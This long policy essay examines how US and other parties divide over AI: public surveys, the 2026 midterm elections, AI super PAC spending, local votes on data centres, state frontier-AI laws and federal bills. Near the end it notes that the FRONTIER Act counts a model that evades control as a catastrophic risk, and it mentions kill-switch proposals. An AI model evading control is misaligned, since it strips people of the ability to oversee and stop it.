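Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians what they expected AI to do to prices, product quality and jobs, and in particular whether it would complement workers' skills or replace them. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by the pattern of their answers instead of by their age or income. Two people who expect higher prices, worse products and fewer jobs would probably end up in the same group even if one is a rich Canadian and the other a poor American.

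Borwein and colleagues found four types of belief about AI. At one end were people who expected it to help both workers and consumers, and at the other was a significant part of the public who saw it as a threat to both. These beliefs predicted which policies people supported. Those who felt threatened preferred policies that delay or prevent job losses, such as restrictions on automation, while the optimists preferred retraining and other help for workers to adapt (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). The beliefs also followed party lines, and Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily turn these differences into a party conflict.

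A single survey can't show whether people's beliefs about AI shape their choice of party or their party shapes their beliefs. Someone who expects AI to take her job may join the party that promises to protect it, or she may expect this because her party told her so. Magistro plans to run four surveys of 2,000 Americans each over 18 months, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*. If beliefs about jobs change before party differences appear, that would support the idea that beliefs are the cause.

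Politicians may also misjudge these beliefs. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of the people they represent, and reports systematic differences in how the two groups think AI will affect companies, consumers and workers. A party that campaigns on its leaders' view of who will lose from AI could therefore fail to win over the people who expect to lose.

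This explanation fits jobs much better than extinction, because if AI killed everyone, there would be no winners for a party to represent. But measures to prevent extinction have winners and losers. If superintelligence were banned, investors would lose a lot of money, and builders and electricians might lose their work on data centres. People who want such a ban could reduce the opposition by compensating some of these losers, or by choosing limits that leave most useful AI alone. Either would be cheaper before companies invest even more.

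### Holding office

The fourth explanation is that people trust a powerful technology more when their own side is in charge of it. The sociologist Jason Jones has asked 11 Americans every day since April 2024 whether they support further development of AI. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024, updated to May 2026) reports answers from 8,551 people. Republicans have been more supportive than Democrats since December 2024, the month after Trump won the election. Jones suggests that support for powerful new technologies may depend on how much power a person's party has in Washington.

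His exact date is uncertain because the survey had only eleven respondents a day, or about 330 a month, which leaves small groups from each party. They also come from an online panel that doesn't perfectly represent the country. But Pew's much larger surveys fit the idea. In those, the party that didn't hold the White House was always more worried, except for a tie in 2025.

That is still weak evidence, because the presidency has changed parties only once since Pew began asking. At about the same time, among other changes, AI became much more capable, companies started building huge data centres, and rich technology investors gained influence over a Republican president. Because a Republican has been president since January 2025, nobody can tell from current polls whether Republicans are calmer about AI because they are conservative or because their party is in power. To separate the two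 explanations, researchers need to compare cases where the left governs and the right is in opposition with cases where the right governs and the left is in opposition.

For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched these with word lists in many languages and found 19,411 that might be about AI. They then used a language model to select the 5,317 that connected AI to work, or about one in every 285 speeches collected.

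The model labelled each speech by whether it described AI as a threat to workers, an opportunity or both, and by what the speaker wanted to do. It had no information about the speaker's type of party or whether that party was in government. On 538 speeches that a person had also read, the model's labels for relevance matched the person's 98 percent of the time. Agreement on the finer labels was somewhat lower but still good.

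Speakers mostly wanted more AI. Of all the responses they proposed, 55.2 percent were to invest in AI or help people adopt it, 21.8 percent were to regulate or restrict it, 20.6 percent were to train workers, and only 2.3 percent were to compensate people who lost out. The parties differed a great deal:

| Type of party | How its speakers described AI at work | Most common response |
|---|---|---|
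| Radical left | A threat in about nine speeches out of ten; an opportunity in fewer than one in three | Regulate or restrict |
| Green | More often a threat | Evenly divided between regulation and investment |
| Social democratic | A threat and an opportunity about equally often | Invest and adopt |
| Liberal, Christian democratic, conservative and radical right | An opportunity in 80 to 86 percent of speeches; a threat in about a third | Invest and adopt |

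The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a speech could describe AI as both, and they exclude speeches that did not clearly describe it as either.

Chueri and Törnberg then compared parties in government with parties in opposition. They controlled for party type, country and year, so that, for example, they compared conservatives in office with conservatives out of office. Governing parties were more likely to call AI an opportunity and favour investment, while opposition parties were more likely to call it a threat and favour regulation. This difference was separate from the one between left and right, and smaller.

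Both ideology and holding office seem to affect how parties view AI. Chueri and Törnberg think governments are more positive because they are responsible for economic growth and modernising public services, but they don't claim to have proved that entering office changes a party's view. The more moderate parties of each type may instead be more likely to get into government, and they may have liked AI all along. To rule that out, researchers would have to follow the same parties before and after they win an election.

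The speeches also count against a simple version of the argument about winners and losers. Earlier research found that workers whose jobs are at risk from automation are more likely to vote for the radical right, yet radical-right parties described AI as an opportunity about as often as conservatives did. Hawley and Steve Bannon, who do speak for worried workers, are therefore still unusual by international standards.

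The biggest limitation is that all these speeches were about AI and work, not extinction. Even among the speeches about regulation, the largest topic was copyright and the protection of creative workers and the media. A government may also react differently to a possible catastrophe than to a change in the job market. Britain's Conservative government was keen on the AI industry, but in November 2023 it hosted the first international summit on AI safety, with loss of control on the agenda.

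### Britain, Germany and the European Parliament

British voters on the left and right also see AI differently, but they differ little over whether to regulate it. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, compared the most left-wing and most right-wing thirds of their respondents. Seventy-six percent of the left-wing group and 70 percent of the right-wing group said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. Income and computer skills mattered more than politics.

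The two groups disagreed more about particular uses of AI. Sixty-three percent of the left-wing group feared that facial recognition would lead the police to accuse innocent people, against 45 percent of the right-wing group. They also disagreed about using AI to decide who should get welfare benefits, but hardly at all about using it to detect cancer. Jacobson and colleagues found a similar pattern among American legislators, who divided over AI in policing but not over driverless cars.

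Labour had governed Britain for a year when the report appeared, yet people on the left were still more worried than people on the right about nearly every use of AI. If holding office fully explained the difference, the right should have been more worried. But Sippy and colleagues measured people's values, not which party they support, and many left-wing people in Britain don't think of Labour as their party.

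For *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans whether companies should adjust what their AI systems produce. Both groups strongly supported adjustments for accuracy and safety, but were more cautious about adjustments to correct bias or to show the world as it ought to be. Among Americans, ideology made more difference to views on showing the world as it ought to be. Campaigners who want support from both sides therefore have some reason to keep safety separate from arguments about social justice. However, "safety" in this survey meant things like refusing to explain how to build a weapon.

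The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Given that margin, the main centre-right and centre-left groups can't have been on opposite sides. The act even requires companies that develop the most powerful models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models pose. Left and right had divided over policing when members voted on the details in June 2023. The centre-right group wanted exceptions to a ban on live facial recognition in public places, and the rest of the Parliament voted them down.

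The final vote is limited evidence of agreement between left and right on AI, because the European Parliament passes most of its laws through deals between the large groups. No single party governs there, so the vote can't show whether holding office changes how parties think about AI. It does show that left and right can agree on rules for the most powerful models when the institutions encourage them to bargain.

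### What an opposition might do in office

Trump's term runs until January 2029, and while he is president the Democrats are at least partly in opposition. If a Democrat then becomes president, each explanation leads to a different prediction:

| If the split comes mainly from | Democrats would probably | Republicans would probably |
|---|---|---|
| Old disputes | Keep supporting regulation | Keep resisting new agencies and treaties |
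| Leaders' signals | Follow the new president, in either direction | Follow whoever leads their party by then |
| Winners and losers | Defend those of their voters whom AI has hurt | Do the same for theirs |
| Holding office | Become keener on AI and less keen on limits | Become more worried and keener on limits |

No single explanation fits all the evidence. When Biden was president, Republican voters were more worried about AI than Democratic voters, which fits the explanation that people worry more when the other party is in power. But Republican legislators and local officials were less keen on regulation than Democratic ones, even though their party was in opposition. Worry may depend a good deal on who is in power, while support for regulation may depend more on ideology. If so, Republicans under a Democratic president would become more anxious about AI without wanting a new federal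 agency to deal with it.

Democrats might also become less strict about AI once they are responsible for the economy. In Britain, Labour had still not introduced its promised AI law a year after taking office. Chueri and Törnberg's example speeches include one from 2025 in which a Labour speaker accepted that AI would displace some workers and emphasised free training for them. Governing parties don't always soften, though. Another example is a 2026 speech in which a speaker from Australia's governing Labor Party wanted tighter limits. Specific promises made before the Democrats win the presidency, such as a named bill with a deadline, would be a stronger reason to expect strict AI rules from them.

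The effect of holding office could also help campaigners. A split that depends on who is president will weaken or reverse when the presidency changes hands, whereas the split over climate change has survived five presidents. For a short period after such a change, the new governing party might still feel bound by its promises while the new opposition has begun to worry. Campaigners with a bill ready at that point could have a better chance of winning votes from both parties.

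## Whether the 2026 midterm elections gave voters a choice on AI

The elections of 3 November 2026 were a test of whether party competition passes on voters' wishes about AI. AI had been in the news all autumn, and most voters wanted the government to do more about it. In several states they had a real choice on data centres, but they had a much less distinct choice on the regulation of AI itself and almost none on the risk of human extinction from AI.

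### What the candidates offered

Neither party had agreed on whether or how the federal government should regulate AI, according to a *New York Times* report carried by Infobae. The choice voters had on AI therefore depended on where they lived.

The choice was clearest in Ohio's Senate race. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat, called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" in one advertisement and blamed him in another for the number of data centres in the state (FOX 2 Detroit, *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026). Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the Republican Senate campaign committee had warned that data centres were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Brown won by 50 percent to 45.

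In Texas, both candidates for governor said they would restrict data centres. Gina Hinojosa wanted a moratorium and said that Greg Abbott's pause in permits existed "in name only". The campaign group Public Citizen gave her claim some support when it found that the state was still issuing some permits. Voters had to decide which candidate to believe more than which policy they preferred.

Michigan's Senate race came closest to giving voters a choice about AI itself. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who won, wanted a complete pause in AI development. The Republican, Mike Rogers, broke with Trump, called for guardrails against rapid advances in AI and promised to make regulation one of his priorities. Neither candidate proposed leaving the industry unregulated, but a pro-AI group still spent about $1 million on Rogers, according to Gage.

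Other Democrats attacked Republicans over a past vote. Curi (2026), in *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races*, describes a $4 million advertising campaign by the populist group Tomorrow Together against four House Republicans in Wisconsin, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. The four, who all lost, had voted in May 2025 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. This gave voters a record to judge, which is how party competition should work. But the ban on state regulation was one provision in a much larger bill, and nearly every Republican senator voted to remove it a few weeks later.

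Human extinction was a minor theme of the elections. After winning re-election, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, accused technology executives of building bunkers while warning that their own product might end humanity. But many Democrats in Congress had not taken up Bernie Sanders's proposals to ban superintelligence and pause other AI development. In most places, people who wanted either policy could not support it by voting for a Democrat.

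### Which party voters trusted on AI

In September, *The New York Times* and Siena University asked voters which party they trusted more on AI. Forty-two percent chose the Republicans and 40 percent the Democrats, effectively a tie. AI was still the Republicans' best issue in the survey, because Democrats led on all the others, including the economy, immigration and foreign wars. Less than two months later, Republicans lost both chambers of Congress.

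An Associated Press-NORC poll found much less confidence in either party, with 23 percent trusting the Democrats more, 21 percent the Republicans and 39 percent neither. Many people who named a party in the Siena poll may have had little faith in it. On election day, 43 percent of voters in an exit poll still trusted neither party on AI. Part of this distrust was a general dislike of both parties. The National Memo's *Beyond Midterm's 'Blue Wave,' Voter Perceptions Of Both Parties Are Changing* (2026) reports that 59 percent of voters had an unfavourable opinion of the Republicans and 54 percent of the Democrats.

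In February and March, Annenberg's researchers asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas. Twenty-four percent of people said she would have done about the same on AI regulation, a higher share than in any other area. Seventy-three percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans thought she would have done better on it, a gap of 65 points. The gap was 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

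The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) presents this as a sign that AI has polarised people less than other issues. That is true, but 65 points is still a huge gap. Few people could have known what Harris would have done about AI, so most respondents were probably saying what they thought of Harris and Trump.

Polls for groups on the Democratic side found a clear advantage for the party. In the four districts where Tomorrow Together advertised, voters trusted Democrats more than Republicans, by 7 to 10 points, to hold AI executives accountable. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that a Hart Research poll for the campaign group Climate Power put Democrats 21 points ahead on data centres among voters in battleground areas. Both groups wanted to show that the subject helps Democrats, so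 their figures call for some caution. Their polls also asked narrower questions than the Siena poll did, on issues where Democrats had campaigned hard. Voters could easily have noticed that Democrats were tougher on data centres without believing they had a better plan for AI.

The Siena poll also ended on 13 September, the day before Trump loudly opposed new guardrails. Some voters may have seen a bigger difference between the parties after that, but 43 percent trusted neither party in November, which suggests that many did not.

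### How 1 percent and 56 percent can both be right

Fewer than 1 percent of voters in the Siena poll said AI or data centres would be the most important issue in their vote. Yet in the NBC News exit poll, 56 percent called the subject either "crucial" to their vote for Congress (23 percent) or a "major" factor (33 percent).

The two questions measure different things, because a voter can name only one most important issue but can call any number of issues major. In exit poll results published by CBS News (2026), about nine in ten voters called the cost of living a major factor, and about as many said the same of government corruption. Someone angry about prices, corruption and the data centre down the road would have said "the economy" to one pollster and "major" to the other. Hearing a subject named also prompts people to say it matters, even if they would never have brought it up.

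Data centres are also partly an economic issue. A voter who expects one to raise her electricity bill might reasonably count it as part of the cost of living.

The exit poll asked about the most important issue facing the country, but it can't show how many people would have picked AI, because AI wasn't one of the options. Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026) lists the six answers NBC offered: the economy (39 percent), the state of democracy (33), immigration (14), health care (8), foreign policy (4) and crime (3). CNN's figures, in Blaze Media's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026), are almost identical. NBC worked with other news organisations on the poll, so matching numbers from several broadcasters probably come from the same interviews and don't confirm one another.

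It is also unclear how much the 56 percent reflects opinion about AI. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* describes NBC's question as being about "AI and data centers", while Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Voters who were thinking of noise, water and electricity were not expressing an opinion about what AI companies should be allowed to build in the data centres.

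### Whether AI changed votes

Voters who called AI and data centres crucial backed Democrats by 66 percent to 31. The figures would look much the same if the issue had won Democrats no votes, though campaigners can easily read them as proof that it won some.

Of every 100 voters, 23 called the subject crucial, and about 15 of those voted Democratic and 7 Republican. The exit poll doesn't show how those 15 would have voted if AI had never come up. Here are two possibilities:

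| | Would have voted Democratic anyway | Switched from Republican because of AI | Exit poll result | Effect on the Democrats' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI changed no votes | 15 | 0 | 15 to 7 | None |
| AI changed three votes | 12 | 3 | 15 to 7 | 6 points larger |

Each switch takes a vote from one party and gives it to the other, so three switches add six points to the lead. That would be enough to decide many elections, but the exit poll would show the same 15 to 7 in both cases.

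A lopsided figure would be likely even if AI changed nothing. Democrats were already more hostile to data centres, so they were more likely to call them crucial. Voters as a whole also favoured Democrats that day. Three-quarters of the NBC sample thought the economy was doing badly, and 70 percent of them voted Democratic, so these voters alone gave Democrats about 52 percent of the whole sample. The Democratic share among people who called AI crucial, 66 percent, was at most 14 points higher than in the sample as a whole.

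Better evidence comes from an August survey of 1,000 adults, which the researchers who ran it described in Talking Points Memo. Opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48 percent to 25. They were still more likely to plan to vote Democratic after the researchers took account of their party, ideology and background, so the difference isn't just that Democrats dislike data centres. But the cause could run the other way. Someone who has lost patience with Trump because of prices may turn against the data centres he promotes.

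CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. According to the National Memo article, about 6 percent of Republican voters chose a Democrat, compared with 5 percent in 2024, although voters often misremember how they voted last time. If that estimate is roughly right, few additional Republicans voted for Democrats for any reason, including AI. More of Trump's 2024 voters than Harris's stayed at home, and AI may have discouraged a few of them. AI may also have swayed some independents, whose support was critical to the Democrats' victory.

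A small effect could still have decided individual seats. In southern Minnesota, the Democrat Jake Johnson beat Representative Brad Finstad by 317 votes out of about 325,000. If 159 of Johnson's voters had chosen Finstad, he would have kept his seat.

### What the money bought

Much of the money in the campaign over AI went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The two largest super PAC networks focused on AI were Leading the Future, which Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman fund, and Public First, which Anthropic supports. The table combines figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) and Gage.

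| Network | Side | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation | At least $54 million | 41 of the 48 candidates it backed had won, with two races uncalled |
| Public First | Stricter regulation | More than $63 million | 10 of the 17 candidates it backed won |
| Tomorrow Together | Against allies of the AI industry | Included $4 million on four House races | All 6 of its targets lost |
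| Guardrails Alliance | Against allies of the AI industry | Not stated | All 5 of its general-election targets lost |

The totals for the first two networks are higher than those in federal election records because the federal figures, which Gage uses, cover only money spent directly for or against candidates for Congress or president. These groups also spent elsewhere. Leading the Future, for instance, spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, a candidate for governor of Florida.

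The results are a poor guide to how much influence the groups had. Leading the Future won 41 races, largely by supporting candidates in safe seats. By Gage's count, it entered three competitive general elections and lost all three. It also backed Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith of Mississippi in a close race that the Democrats won. The populist groups' perfect record is just as hard to interpret, because most of their targets were Republicans in a very bad year for the party. One target, Jimmy Gomez of California, was a Democrat, so the national swing can't explain his defeat.

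Both large networks spent most of their money before the general election. According to an analysis by The Intercept, published five days before the vote and reported in HR NEWS (2026), they had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections. A primary is a good place to spend money because few people vote and they can't use party labels to tell the candidates apart. Primaries also decide who will be on the ballot in November, so most voters never get the chance to consider a candidate who loses in June because of this spending.

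The most expensive example was the Democratic primary in a Manhattan congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future made him its first target and spent about $8 million against him. Public First spent $13 million by one count and $15 million by another to support him. With 85 percent of the vote counted, Bores had 35 percent and Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator, had 39 percent.

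This was Leading the Future's biggest success, but it isn't clear that its spending caused Bores's defeat. Lasher had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman, and a group backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent $10 million supporting him. The attacks may even have helped Bores. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, noted that he was far from the front of a crowded field until Leading the Future attacked him. The network also lost donors because of the attacks. After the primary, Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation following protests from OpenAI's staff. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

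In Texas's tenth district, Leading the Future's network paid for an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican who went on to win his primary. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, reports that the advertisement called him a "Trump conservative" and spoke of American technology investment and the race with China, but didn't mention AI directly. A voter could have chosen Gober because of it without learning that its sponsors wanted light AI regulation. Political spending distorts voters' choices more when advertisements leave out the issue than when they argue openly for an unpopular position.

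Candidates who benefited from Leading the Future's spending didn't always agree with its donors. Donalds publicly supported state AI laws that the donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the main Democrats the network backed, said he wanted "federal guardrails".

The AI networks also spent much less than some individual donors. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election. About $224 million of that supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race, according to Miller and colleagues. Musk has many interests besides AI, so his spending wasn't only about AI.

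### Data centres on the ballot

Some Americans could vote on data centres without choosing a party. Communities in ten states held 41 local votes on 3 November, and voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people, which rejected a requirement for public hearings before large industrial projects. Other trackers give slightly different totals, partly because they include different measures.

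Few of these votes were about banning data centres outright. Many of the new limits apply only to projects that would use more than a set amount of power, typically 25 megawatts, and others last for a limited period, such as 180 days. In Ohio, however, 76 percent of voters in Urbana and 77 percent in Hubbard chose complete bans. A Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

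A ballot measure lets people vote on AI without weighing it against other issues, as they must when they choose a party. Someone can reject a data centre and still vote Republican in every race. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77 percent of voters across the local measures chose limits, which means many of them must also have voted Republican.

More than half the measures came from citizens' petitions rather than elected officials. The campaign group Data Center Resistance claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. The group has a reason to exaggerate, but even a much smaller advantage would show that the side that spends more doesn't always win when voters are asked a clear question about a building they can picture.

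These places were not typical of the country, however, because opponents had the strongest reason to collect signatures where they expected to win. Local votes would also do little to prevent human extinction, because a company refused by one town can build its data centre elsewhere and train the same model there. The new limits may even help companies that already have data centres, because they will face fewer new competitors and can charge higher rents.

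### Whether Democrats won a mandate on AI

Los Angeles Times' *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota U.S. House district following recount* (2026) reports that the Democrats will have at least 260 of the 435 House seats in January, with two Louisiana seats going to run-offs on 12 December. This will be their largest majority since the election of 1990. They also won 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026).

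Greg Casar and others on the left have treated this victory as a mandate to confront the AI industry. Their reading has some support from Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, who told Miller and colleagues that AI and data centres were "certainly a factor" and that the message about beating China "did not resonate at all" where it needed to. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

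But most evidence about why people voted as they did concerns Trump and the economy. In the same poll, 44 percent said they were voting partly to oppose Trump. CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump" and found that voters whose finances had worsened backed Democrats. Yoon (2026) reports in *Democrats win 260th House seat with another upset victory* that Johnson and other Democrats in the Midwest talked about tariffs, the war with Iran, the cost of living and corruption.

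AI is hard to separate from these complaints. A Minnesota analyst quoted by Yoon summed up the mood among farmers as "If tech guys are getting rich and I can't even afford diesel". Farmers who felt like that were angry about both prices and the people who own AI companies. But lower diesel prices would address much of their complaint, and a law on frontier AI would not.

The winning Democrats don't agree about AI either. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, concluded that there was no single Democratic mandate on AI, since the party had won in very different states with very different candidates. The party's early plans for the new Congress also suggest this, as its 100-day agenda concentrates on living costs and oversight of Trump, with quick votes to reverse cuts to Medicaid and restore tax credits for health insurance.

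At most, the results show that Democrats could attack data centres in Ohio, Texas and South Carolina without losing, and that local voters wanted limits almost everywhere they had a say. That is a fair basis for making data centres pay for their own power or giving towns more control over them, but a weak one for a licensing system or a ban on superintelligence, because very few candidates asked for either.

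Politicians can still act on a mandate they only believe they have. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened" of opposing voters on AI than of the industry's money. If he is right, the 56 percent in the exit poll may affect what they do, even though it doesn't show that AI changed any votes.

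## Whether party conflict blocks AI laws

Congress still passes many laws with votes from both parties, but party conflict makes a strong federal law on frontier AI harder to pass. Since 2025 three states have passed laws to reduce catastrophic risks from the most capable models, and Congress has passed none. Democrats govern all three states and didn't need the Republican votes that they need in Congress. The hardest argument in Congress in 2026 was over whether a federal law should override the state ones.

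### How often the parties pass laws together

James Curry and Frances Lee's *Non-Party Government* (2019) examines the votes on every law that Congress enacted from 1973 to 2016. Each party became much more united, yet recent laws passed with nearly as much bipartisan support as those of the 1970s. The paper also tracks the majority party's priorities from 1985 onwards. Recent majorities were more united than earlier ones but failed somewhat more often to enact their priorities. When they succeeded, most of the other party's members in at least one chamber usually voted with them.

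Both sides of the argument about partisanship can use these findings. If most successful laws attract votes from the other party, campaigners have a good reason to look for Republican allies. But parties that fight bitterly evidently still pass laws together, so a split over AI need not prevent AI laws. Votes on enacted laws can't show how many bills failed because of party conflict. Enacted laws may be bipartisan partly because Congress avoids the most divisive subjects.

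The AI bills that have gone furthest in Congress deal with subjects that hardly anyone disagrees about. In 2025 the House voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes without consent, and Trump signed it. Another bill, which would let victims sue, passed the Senate in January 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*. No politician loses donors or supporters by opposing sexual deepfakes, whereas a law on frontier AI would impose costs on some of the richest companies in the country.

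### The 99 to 1 vote

The best-known agreement between the parties on AI stopped a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate's version would instead have denied states that regulated AI a share of $500 million for broadband and AI infrastructure. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, so they needed no Democratic votes and could pass the bill even if three of their 53 senators opposed it.

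Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, disrupted this plan. Her state has a large music industry and had passed a law in 2024 against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She first agreed with Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, on a five-year version with exceptions for artists and children. She then decided the exceptions were too weak and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the ban from the bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

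Democrats wanted to protect the rules that their states were writing. Republicans were under pressure from home. Eichen and colleagues note that 17 Republican governors had publicly opposed the ban, as had state legislators and attorneys general from both parties. A Republican could also object to the federal government overruling the states without having a firm view on AI.

The result makes the Senate look more united than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once it was clear he would lose, and the 47 Democrats needed only four Republicans to defeat it. The 99 senators agreed to reject one proposal without having to choose what should replace it. *AI After The Midterms* (2026), from the law firm Jones Walker, observes that this did not mean they had suddenly agreed on AI policy.

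Later that year, supporters of the ban tried to add it to the annual defence bill, but resistance from both parties defeated them again. These defeats mattered for AI safety. The Democratic congresswoman Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that the ban would have wiped out the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

### Frontier-AI laws in the states

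California's law came first, and New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from it.

| Law | What developers of the most powerful models must do |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents, with deadlines that depend on how serious they are |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish safety plans; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish safety plans; report incidents; pay for an independent safety audit every year |

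The reporting deadlines come from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by CSIS, a Washington think tank. According to Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Illinois is the first state to require audits of large AI models.

These laws mainly require companies to describe their precautions and report their failures, and leave them much freedom to decide which precautions are good enough. OpenAI has to obey all three, and its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* urges other states to copy their main elements. OpenAI dislikes following many different sets of rules, so it has a reason to praise the existing ones, but its support also suggests that they don't burden it much.

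In all three states, Democrats held the governorship and large majorities in both legislative chambers, so they could have passed these laws without any Republican votes. Any Republican support made the laws look more bipartisan, but they are evidence of what one party can do when it controls a state.

However, one-party control didn't guarantee strict rules. Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill that his own party passed in 2024. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* describes the text of New York's law as "severely weakened". In both states, arguments among Democrats, and between Democrats and the industry, determined how strict the law would be.

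California went a little further in 2026, when Newsom signed one law under which a state agency will designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and another that creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to install an off switch, unlike the bill he vetoed in 2024, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

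These states give little support to the idea that competition between the parties produces AI laws, because Democrats there were in no danger of losing power to Republicans over AI. Competition within the party may have helped, since an ambitious legislator in a safe Democratic state can use an AI law to stand out from other Democrats. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has just won a seat in Congress.

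Republican states have also passed AI laws, but on narrower subjects. Tennessee's law covers voices. A 2025 Texas law bans, among other things, AI systems designed to encourage suicide or crime. Utah has required some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with AI.

The Republican proposal most like SB 53 comes from Doug Fiefia, a state representative in Utah. Under his bill, AI companies would have to make their safety protocols public and report incidents, and whistleblowers on their staff would get legal protection. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he withdrew it in 2026 but plans to bring it back next session. In Florida, Republicans let DeSantis's consumer bill lapse out of deference to Trump, so its main obstacle was disagreement among Republicans.

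Three recent, similar laws from Democratic states can't show whether Republicans and Democrats can write frontier-AI rules together. A law from Utah, or from a state where the parties share power, would be much better evidence. After the 2026 elections, another law from a Democratic state is more likely than either of these, because Democrats won full control of six more states, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

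### Proposals in Congress

The parties have already worked together on four federal proposals. Several others, such as Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, have much less Republican support.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte, Republican of California; Lori Trahan, Democrat of Massachusetts | Require safety frameworks, audits and incident reports; let the government suspend a dangerous model |
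| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu, Democrat of California; Nathaniel Moran, Republican of Texas | Require an off switch; let the government order a shutdown |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Trahan | Let people sue developers for harm that their AI causes |
| Cantwell's framework | Maria Cantwell, Democrat of Washington | Set enforceable safety standards; require audits before release and incident reports |

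The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed. It would require every developer of a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks. Any of these developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion would also have to retain a licensed outside organisation that could inspect their records at any time.

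The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons, a serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). Extinction would meet this definition. If the risk is imminent, the commerce secretary could suspend the model's development or use for 90 days at a time and impose fines of up to $10 million a day on a developer that disobeyed.

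"Imminent" is the bill's weakest word for people who fear human extinction, because a company might train an uncontrollable system long before anyone can prove that it is about to cause a disaster. The outside inspectors would also judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test is reasonable for a model that might help a hacker, but two honest inspectors could disagree widely about how to apply it to a small chance of extinction.

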